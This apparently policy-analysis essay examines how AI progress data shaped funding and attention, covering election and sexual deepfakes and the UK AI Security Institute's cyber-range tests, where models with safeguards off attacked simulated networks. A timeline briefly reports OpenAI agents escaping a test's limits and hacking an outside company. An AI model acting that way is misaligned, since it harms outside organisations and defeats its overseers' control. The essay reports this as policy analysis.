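Trends in error rates can mislead funders who don't also look at spending. In 2008 BBN received $13 million for Arabic and then another $5 million for Mandarin. In that phase of GALE it cut its speech recognition errors by 12–17% in Arabic and 5–9% in Mandarin. Per million dollars, errors fell by roughly 0.9–1.3% in Arabic and 1.0–1.8% in Mandarin, so Arabic's lead disappears. A funder who saw only the error rates might have thought Arabic more promising and given it more money. The per-dollar calculation is crude, since the awards also paid for work on translation and Mandarin may be harder, but it is less misleading than the error rates alone.

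The circularity can keep an arbitrary decision going for years. Suppose that research in domains A and B is equally productive, that progress is proportional to spending, and that a funder happens to give £30 million to A and £10 million to B. A will advance three times as fast. If the funder then divides £40 million a year in proportion to progress, the split will stay the same every year. If the funder backs only the fastest domain, B will get nothing from the second year on. Diminishing returns would weaken the effect. If progress grew with the square root of spending, the proportional rule would give A about £25 million in the second year and £23 million in the third, slowly approaching an equal split.

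A funder can reduce the problem by recording money, data and staff alongside the scores. It would learn more by changing the budgets of a few domains for reasons unrelated to their progress, perhaps at random, and tracking how the scores change. DARPA avoided the problem when it chose Arabic and Chinese for GALE, because it based the choice on what the military needed to understand rather than on how fast their error rates were falling.

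## Policy attention to election deepfakes in 2024

Judgements about AI progress can misdirect attention as well as money. Before the 2024 elections, many officials and legislators expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes, because AI was rapidly getting better at imitating faces and voices. Researchers later found few such fakes and no conclusive evidence that they had changed a result. A survey had found in 2019 that most deepfake videos were pornographic, but publishing them became a federal crime in the United States only in 2025. Data on harm would have shown legislators that sexual deepfakes deserved attention, which data on AI progress could not show. But data on harm were not enough to make Congress act promptly, since the 2019 survey had been public for years before it did.

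### How much attention elections received

In January 2024, after surveying about 1,500 experts, the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk to the world and warned that AI was amplifying them. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many people expected the "first AI election". US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were already experimenting with AI.

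The number of American states with rules on election deepfakes rose from five at the end of 2023 to 20 by the November 2024 election, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that tracks these laws. US Senate committees held hearings on election deepfakes in September 2023 and April 2024, and one committee approved three bills that never became law. Twenty technology companies jointly pledged in February 2024 to help detect and counter deceptive election content made with AI. *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, urged the country's communications regulator and Electoral Commission to act before the July election.

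Legislators could also cite one vivid incident. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the tactic on a similar scale.

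### What researchers found

The Turing Institute looked for viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in June and July 2024. It confirmed 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* reports. An earlier count found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. That share is probably too low, because the 112 included 2024 elections that had not yet taken place.

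In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, the Alan Turing Institute gave two main reasons why it had found no conclusive effect of deepfakes on election results across 2024. Politicians and influencers produced much more of the misleading content than AI did, simply by making false statements. People who consumed deepfakes also often already agreed with their message, so the fakes hardened existing divisions without winning over undecided voters.

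Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They judged whether the maker of each had meant to deceive, and found no such intent in 39 cases. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a photo editor. Every estimate was at most a few hundred dollars.

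The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found that "cheap fakes", which are made with ordinary tools, were seven times as common as AI fakes in the misinformation it documented about the US election. In India, for example, someone made a cheap fake by cutting the word "not" from a video of an opposition leader, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

Kapoor and Narayanan's even split between deceptive and non-deceptive uses would be more convincing if independent coders had reproduced it, because intent is a matter of judgement and the two had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster. Their cost estimates matter more to the argument. If a deceiver could already buy a good enough fake for $300, a better image generator adds little to what they could do.

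### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. Researchers find AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having staff look for AI visuals, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). They had identified 33 ads costing about $20 million by May, and 164 costing just under $80 million by early September. In October the count reached 220 ads and $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the total after the election at $187 million and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

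These figures are undercounts, because an ad that uses AI skilfully may escape notice. They can also exaggerate the change, because the researchers count the full cost of an ad that AI only enhanced and may have searched harder in 2026 than in 2024. The sums are still modest by American standards. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races at $463 million for two weeks that autumn, more than three times what the project found for AI ads in the whole cycle.

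Some of the ads were plainly deceptive or close to it. Xinhua describes one that showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards reading "Death to America". By September, 69% of the ads the Wesleyan researchers had found did not disclose the use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state laws. Congress had still passed no law on AI in elections, as Bode and Groome (2026) point out in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*.

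*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) gives an early verdict on the ads' effect. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because Republicans bought most of them and lost heavily in a bad year for the party. Talarico might have won by more without the ads. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

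Chatbots' wrong answers about voting were a less dramatic problem than deepfakes, but may have reached more people. Bode and Groome report that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were about 92–95% accurate, and less accurate in Spanish. They also report that 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about the election. If each of those adults asked one question about how to vote, roughly one American adult in 200 got a wrong answer.

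### Sexual deepfakes

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Deeptrace, a Dutch security company, published the same figure in 2019 after counting 14,678 deepfake videos online. The report also cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (about 350 people) said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent.

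The share of videos is a poor measure of harm, since one fake that swung a national election could matter more than thousands of others. The survey is a better measure because it counts victims, though it misses people who don't know the images exist. Bengio and colleagues warn that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe these abuses are, partly because victims are reluctant to report them.

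California passed laws against both sexual and election deepfakes in October 2019, but most of the larger jurisdictions acted on sexual deepfakes much later.

| Date | Law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Online Safety Act offence, England and Wales | Makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent |
| May 2024 | EU directive on violence against women | Gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing them a crime |
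| May 2025 | Take It Down Act, United States | Makes publishing them a federal crime, and from May 2026 requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| December 2026 | EU ban on nudification apps | Prohibits AI tools that undress people in pictures without their consent |

There is no good evidence that the election hearings delayed any of these laws. Congress passed its law on sexual deepfakes but never passed one on election deepfakes. Although Deeptrace's figure had been available throughout, the pressure for the American law came largely from particular cases, including Texas schoolgirls whose classmate made fake nude pictures of them in 2023 and fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that drew millions of views in January 2024.

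### Why progress data could not tell the two apart

The same advances in image and video generation helped people make both election deepfakes and sexually abusive ones, so a chart of image quality would have looked equally alarming for both. The two differed in what had previously limited the people misusing the technology.

Suppose a convincing fake costs $300 to make without AI and $1 with it. Somebody who wants to mislead a million voters must also pay to reach them, say $20,000, so AI cuts the total by about 1.5%, from $20,300 to $20,001. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate can send the picture round the school for free, so his cost falls by more than 99%, from $300 to $1. He also doesn't need anyone to believe the picture is real, whereas the person misleading voters has to change their minds.

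Kapoor and Narayanan made the first half of this argument before 2024, identifying distribution as the main bottleneck for influence operations. The argument suggests a test for anyone reading a progress chart. If AI makes cheaper the step that has been limiting the abuse, rapid progress is good reason to expect more abuse. Otherwise, the reader needs to watch the step that does limit it, which for election fakes means the cost of reaching voters and the difficulty of persuading them.

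Data on harm avoid some of this guesswork because they record what abusers have done. A legislator in 2023 with Deeptrace's count, a victim survey and a list of known election fakes would have had good reason to deal with sexual deepfakes first. But harm data arrive late. If the forecasts for 2024 had been right, the first good data on election deepfakes would have appeared after the votes were counted, and a country can't easily rerun an election. Progress data are more useful for a harm that would be sudden and hard to reverse, even though they produce more false alarms.

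### The case for the early attention

Policy attention may be one reason why the expected flood of election deepfakes didn't come. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, to limit legal and reputational risks. This explanation competes with Kapoor and Narayanan's, and the heavy penalties for the Biden call could only have strengthened the motive. But the authorities could punish the call under existing rules on automated calls, so the case doesn't show that new AI laws were needed. Deterrence would also have achieved little if deceivers switched to cheap fakes, which most of the new laws did not cover.

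Undetected cases are a more serious difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may have many gaps, and take some comfort from another list, by the German Marshall Fund, which has a similar number of entries, 133. Similar totals don't show that either list is nearly complete. The overlap between them would be more informative. If two teams search independently and find *a* and *b* cases, with *m* in common, a standard estimate of the true total is

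*a* × *b* / *m*.

With lists of 78 and 133, an overlap of 60 would imply about 173 cases in total, while an overlap of 20 would imply about 519. Either estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to find the famous cases and miss the obscure ones, and the two lists cover slightly different periods. Still, a fake has to reach many voters to swing a national election, and by then opponents and journalists have usually seen it. Fakes that stay hidden are more likely to be private messages or calls to small groups, which could matter in a close local race.

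One quiet year does not settle the later risk either. Suppose an official thinks the chance of a seriously damaging election deepfake in each election cycle is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. After one quiet cycle, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to 36%. After two it is 24%, which is still not negligible, and the calculation assumes that the technology stays the same. Margetts made the same qualification in the title of her essay on the 2024 British campaign, *The AI election that wasn't – yet*.

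Some signs already suggest that the bottlenecks could loosen. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets, which gave them distribution they didn't have to buy. Persuasion may be getting easier too. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 76,977 participants in which talking to an AI system moved people's views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. The effect may be much smaller outside the laboratory, where people also hear from the other side. Still, a monitor who watched only for fake videos might miss a more important change in AI's ability to persuade.

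The early attention also had drawbacks. Turing Institute researchers concluded that both AI threats and the hype around them were eroding trust, DIGIT reported after the US election. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, describes experts' worry that voters will start to doubt real recordings, which would help politicians dismiss genuine ones. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the hurried laws, both passed by California the year before.

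On balance, some preparation for 2024 was sensible, since the harm could have been sudden and planning how to expose fakes quickly costs little. The evidence is much weaker for treating election deepfakes as the most urgent problem with synthetic media.

### Why governments respond in bursts

The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner offer an explanation for the long delay over sexual deepfakes. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they examined yearly percentage changes in US federal budget categories since the Second World War. If officials weighed many independent signals and responded to each in proportion, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with many moderate adjustments. They found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a normal distribution would produce.

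They argue that this happens because political leaders can attend to only a few issues at a time, and because institutions make any change difficult. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year. A government that responded in proportion would take one unit of action each year. A real government may do nothing for five years, until a scandal forces the issue onto the agenda, and then have to take six units at once. It may well take eight or ten, because officials who suddenly focus on one alarming signal tend to give too little weight to everything else.

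Sexual deepfakes fit this pattern fairly well, with a warning in 2019 and a cluster of laws from 2024 to 2026. Attention to cyber security also rose sharply after incidents in 2026. Election deepfakes fit less well, because legislators acted on a forecast and one phone call before there had been much harm. We also can't conclude from the budget data that any particular burst is an overreaction, because a large change may be what is needed after years of neglect.

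The theory implies that publishing a better chart every quarter will not by itself make policy steadier. Officials will probably ignore it until something goes wrong. A monitor can prepare for that moment by keeping base rates and draft measures ready. In the week of the Biden call, for example, legislators could have used a figure for how many deceptive election messages involved AI. Exaggerating a gradual trend to get noticed sooner is riskier, since it may set off the overreaction that Jones and Baumgartner describe.

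Governments could also agree in advance on a trigger for responding. For example, a minister might promise to answer in Parliament within three months if a yearly survey found that more than 1% of adults had been victims of sexual deepfakes. This would force a small response while the problem was still growing. The trigger should depend on harm, or on the step that limits the abuse, because a trigger based on image quality would have been met for election and sexual deepfakes at the same time.

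## Britain's tests of AI hacking skill and its October 2026 spending

By October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published evidence that AI was improving quickly at hacking. On 24 October the Treasury announced more than £600 million for AI, including £130 million for cyber defence. AISI's measurements probably helped to put AI security on ministers' agenda, but they don't explain how the Treasury divided the money. The largest item was for biosecurity, although AISI's steepest published trend was in hacking. About a third of the total went to industry, jobs and local projects.

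### How AISI measures hacking skill

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons with a version of METR's method. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on 80% success, whereas METR's headline figures use 50%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

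AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task, which keeps results for different models comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the cap also understates what these models can do. In longer tests, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models benefit most from a larger allowance, so the cap probably makes progress look slower than it would to an attacker who can pay for extra tokens.

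AISI then fits a trend to the record-setting models, as METR does.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| February 2026, slowest result with one model left out | 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| February 2026, fastest result with one model left out | 4.1 months | 7.6 times |

The November estimate implies that the horizon grows 8-fold over two years, and the February estimate implies 34-fold growth. Some of this difference may come from the method rather than from faster progress. The November estimate appears to cover progress since early 2023, when models could complete only tasks of less than ten minutes. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The AI Security Institute had also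 described the November figure of eight months as an upper bound, and all its task lengths were then experts' estimates.

The range from 4.1 to 5.0 months shows that no single model determines the February result, but it doesn't include uncertainty about the tasks, which is probably larger. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is somewhat reassuring because METR uses different tasks and the figure is close to AISI's own.

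Soon afterwards, the tests became too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the long tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after the AI Security Institute (AISI) removed the token cap. AISI could not tell whether these results reflected a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

A funder relying on either trend would have planned for the wrong year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which would run until the end of 2028 at the November rate and until August 2027 at the February rate. Claude Mythos Preview was completing tasks of that length by mid-2026. Six tasks are weak evidence for an eight-hour horizon, but even the faster estimate seems to have been about a year too slow.

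### Zero Energy

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range so far, which has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
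| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, another early range | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median time and cost are a better guide.

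| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rates can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, because a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty. The times and costs do differ, and they will remain useful for comparing models that all succeed.

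AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so they don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits. The test network was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems, no real users and no security team watching or responding. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models wider initial access to the company's systems than AISI had planned, though without any passwords. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes may be able to do considerably more.

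Both descriptions can be right. The results may well understate technical skill while overstating how often the models would succeed against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and shut it down. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which should help measure the difference.

Zero Energy is also a poor basis for estimating a trend. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while its successors always did. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved it with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI also says the range is much harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference. A minister can learn from these results that AI has passed a particular level, which is useful, but can't learn how long the next level will take.

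### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as AISI's results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes much of the detail. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but that helps only if someone is monitoring the network and can act in time. The NCSC also warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

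The NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, replace old systems that nobody can repair or monitor, and install security updates within hours instead of days. It also said that any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC acknowledged that none of the practical advice was new, but the measurements gave organisations a reason to follow it sooner.

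These measurements also give a rough deadline. OpenAI can restrict who uses GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download and alter it. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. That is too soon for most research grants to help, so most of the useful work before the deadline is maintenance.

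### The package of 24 October

The Treasury announced its AI spending plans four days before the Budget. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) gives the main amounts, and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists the smaller ones.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
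| AI Security Institute | £120m | More testing and research, and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British firms |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m | Investment in British AI companies |
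| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60m | Research and development |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Work with mayoral authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Economic research |
| UK Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Skills in chip design |
| Work on AI and jobs | £10m a year | Study of how AI will change employment and industry |

Including one year of the work on jobs, the total is roughly £620 million. Biosecurity, AISI and cyber defence together receive £415 million, about two thirds of it. Cyber defence gets £35 million less than biosecurity.

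### AISI's biology and chemistry findings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures biology and chemistry differently from hacking. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models did clearly worse than the biologists in 2022 and first overtook them in early 2024. By 2025 the best scored roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the biologists' 38%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

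AISI's study of people without scientific training is more informative about danger. Some participants used leading AI models to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions), and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with AI. Writing a good protocol is still far from carrying it out, and AISI found that models struggled to complete some biological design work from start to finish.

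None of these results gives a doubling time to compare with the one for hacking. A percentage score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. On the biology questions, even a perfect model would score only about 160% above the expert baseline. So the hacking trend is steeper partly because AISI measured it on a scale with no upper limit.

The Treasury may still have had good reasons to give more to biology. A serious epidemic could do more damage than a serious cyber attack, so slower AI progress in biology may matter more. Companies also have good reasons to buy cyber defence, whereas no company earns much by watching a whole country for new diseases. In the marginal-value formula, these points would give biology higher importance and less spending by others. New medicines and surveillance systems take years to develop, so the money has to come early. They would also be useful against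 natural outbreaks, even if AI never helped anyone cause one. But the Treasury published no calculation of this kind, so an outsider can't tell whether £165 million is about right or merely what was available.

### Whether the measurements caused the spending

A measurement can have caused the October spending only if ministers knew about it by then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | AISI estimates internally that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months |
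| April | AISI reports the first model to complete The Last Ones |
| June | British and allied cyber agencies warn about AI-powered attacks |
| July | OpenAI's agents escape the limits of a test and hack an outside company |
| 12 October | Ministers announce wider use of AI in the government's cyber defences |
| Week before 24 October | The PHP2Shell flaws force government websites offline |
| 24 October | The Treasury announces its package |
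| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| 29 November | AISI writes to the Prime Minister |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results |

AISI's most dramatic finding, the Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra, came too late to influence the October spending, but the earlier trends were available in time. In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. That wording would suit explaining a doubling time of a few months to a company director, though the agencies had other evidence too. Ministers may also have seen private results. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), dated 12 October, mentions that AISI was already testing the latest generation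 of models.

In its passage on security, the Treasury argued that Britain would gain economically from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber and biological threats, and that security would give investors confidence. It did not cite any score or doubling time there. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, spoke of staying ahead of people who want to use AI to do harm. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, mentioned both emerging threats and a wish for independence, saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." John Healey, the Chancellor, focused on workers and the national interest. Only some of these justifications depend on AI getting better at hacking, and because they were made in public, they don't prove what persuaded anyone in private.

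The PHP2Shell flaws are a strong rival explanation for the cyber funding. They may have increased the sums or made them easier to defend, but they probably did not create the policy. The flaws pushed government websites across Europe offline in the week before the announcement, according to Stan, and governments usually respond faster to a visible failure than to a chart. But the 12 October announcement had already committed ministers to extending two pilot projects in which AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and budget measures normally take weeks to negotiate.

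The flaws also have some connection to AI progress. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called that week a reminder that "AI exposes some of our digital world's weaknesses". If AI is making such flaws easier to find, then incidents like this are one way ministers learn of AI progress, and the trend and the incident could both have caused the spending. Judging how far this applies would require a detailed history of how people found and exploited the PHP2Shell flaws.

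Earlier incidents had also added pressure. The July hack, in which an AI system acted outside the laboratory, led Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, to write to Narayan seven weeks before the package. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough.

For biosecurity, contributions from companies may have mattered more than incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which pay for using their AI. The government is giving the laboratory £100 million, so each public pound could come with up to £2 in credits. Credits are worth less to the laboratory than cash because it can spend them only on using the companies' AI. If £1 of credit is worth 25p to the laboratory, each public pound brings up to 50p of extra value,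 and only if the companies would not have given the credits anyway. The credits also cost the companies less than their face value, since the price of using a model normally includes a profit.

Most of the rest of the spending is industrial policy. A government that wanted a larger AI industry would have reason to pay for the investment fund, the procurement scheme and the chip academy even if AI had made no progress at hacking. The £25 million for British firms within the National Cyber Shield serves both security and industrial aims, and the Treasury emphasised the jobs it expected in Edinburgh and Manchester.

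The measurements seem to be part of the reason for the spending. They best explain the £120 million for AISI, since tests that become too easy have to be replaced, and they explain the cyber money fairly well. They can't explain why biology got more than cyber defence or why the package included chip design. Comparing the Treasury's earlier drafts with the dates when ministers received AISI's results would be a much better test. Without those records, the claim that the measurements influenced the spending rests mostly on the order of events.

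### Whether the money meets the need

Stan points out that the Treasury did not say when the new cyber tools would come into use, or how far they would act without human oversight. The missing date is a serious gap because the NCSC expects open models to have similar hacking ability during 2027, and a NERV Centre that opened in 2028 would be too late to anticipate that danger, as it was meant to.

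In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* argued that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and that AI was uncovering long-standing weaknesses. On this view, tools that find flaws are only part of the answer. Suppose a hospital group finds 40 flaws a month and its staff can fix 50. A better tool that finds 200 would lead to only 10 more repairs a month and a growing backlog of known flaws. The group would gain more from hiring engineers or replacing old equipment. The government's pilots fixed flaws as well as finding them, so officials evidently understand this, but the two largest cyber spending items are both described in terms of AI tools.

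Attackers may also be able to use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this argument in September. An attacker can let an agent experiment and ignore its mistakes, but a hospital has to check what an agent will do before letting it change systems that patients depend on. If Chismon is right, equal progress in the underlying models will widen the gap between attack and defence, and money for AI defence may achieve less than a chart of that progress would suggest.

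For several months, though, the predicted attacks were hard to see. Martin notes that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In September, this resembled the case of election deepfakes, where the expected flood did not come. But AI lowers the cost of the limiting step more for hacking than it did for deepfakes. Complex attacks have long been limited by skilled labour, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, an attacker could pay for nearly 600 runs with $100,000.

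By late November there was some evidence of harm. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham also said that one of these attacks had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

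Burnham's comparison is not very informative because it could be true of small numbers. If there had been two reports a month, 13 in November would have been enough. After months of warnings, victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI and mention it. A count of all serious attacks, with or without AI, would be harder to distort. Still, the rise had been predicted from the measurements, and ministers would have started later if they had waited for it to happen.

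### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about a broader danger (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to the committee the next day. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

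The letter's effect on attention was clearer than the effect of AISI's measurements on spending. Burnham said AISI had influenced his decision to speak out, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He then set out four principles for an agreement among the G20 countries, whose meetings Britain will chair in 2027: human control, openness about risks, independent checking of developers, and using AI for good.

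The Straits Times attributes to the letter the view that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment on the letter, and the passage he had just quoted calls the extent of the process "highly uncertain". The difference is small, but a reader of the news report would think AISI had reached a firmer conclusion than the one in the quoted passage.

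### Whether AISI has a conflict of interest

AISI measures how dangerous AI is becoming, advises the Prime Minister about it, and is about to receive another £120 million to study it. It also gives grants for alignment research. An alarming result is therefore better for its budget than a reassuring one. This incentive could influence its findings even if its staff falsify nothing, because they choose which tests to build, which results to emphasise and when to publish.

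A worried minister should discount AISI's warnings somewhat but not ignore them. Suppose the minister thinks there is an even chance that a danger is growing. If a neutral body would warn 90% of the time when the danger was growing and 20% when it was not, its warning would raise the probability to 82%. A body that gains from alarm might warn 95% and 60% of the time, so its warning would raise the probability only to 61%. The discount should be larger for judgements, such as how worrying a trend is, than for results like 12 successful runs out of 12, which leave less room for interpretation.

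AISI also has a reason to be gentle with AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute can't legally force companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. AISI could benefit from overstating the danger of AI in general while being too kind to each company whose models it wants to test, so this pressure and the pressure to exaggerate don't simply cancel out.

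Onwurah's September letter was about a more direct conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who chaired the public research funder ARIA, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs. Onwurah objected that ARIA spends taxpayers' money on research, much of it related to AI. Clifford could resign from one of the posts, but AISI has no similar way out because studying the danger is its job, just as a public health agency has to count the diseases it is funded to fight.

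The best evidence that AISI doesn't exaggerate is its record. If it did, models should often fall short of its predictions. Instead, AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times in 2026, and it expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. It also published the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its token cap makes models look weaker. METR, which receives none of the Treasury's money, found a similar doubling time. The NCSC's agreement is weaker support, because the NCSC helped to design Zero Energy and the October package includes a new NCSC training centre in Manchester.

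The government could still reduce the temptation fairly cheaply. It could fix AISI's budget for several years, whatever the tests show, and pay a group that gets none of that budget to repeat a sample of the tests. It could also ask AISI to publish its forecasts before each round of testing, so that outsiders could check whether its errors increasingly overstate the danger.

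## Science funding and the fields where AI moves fastest

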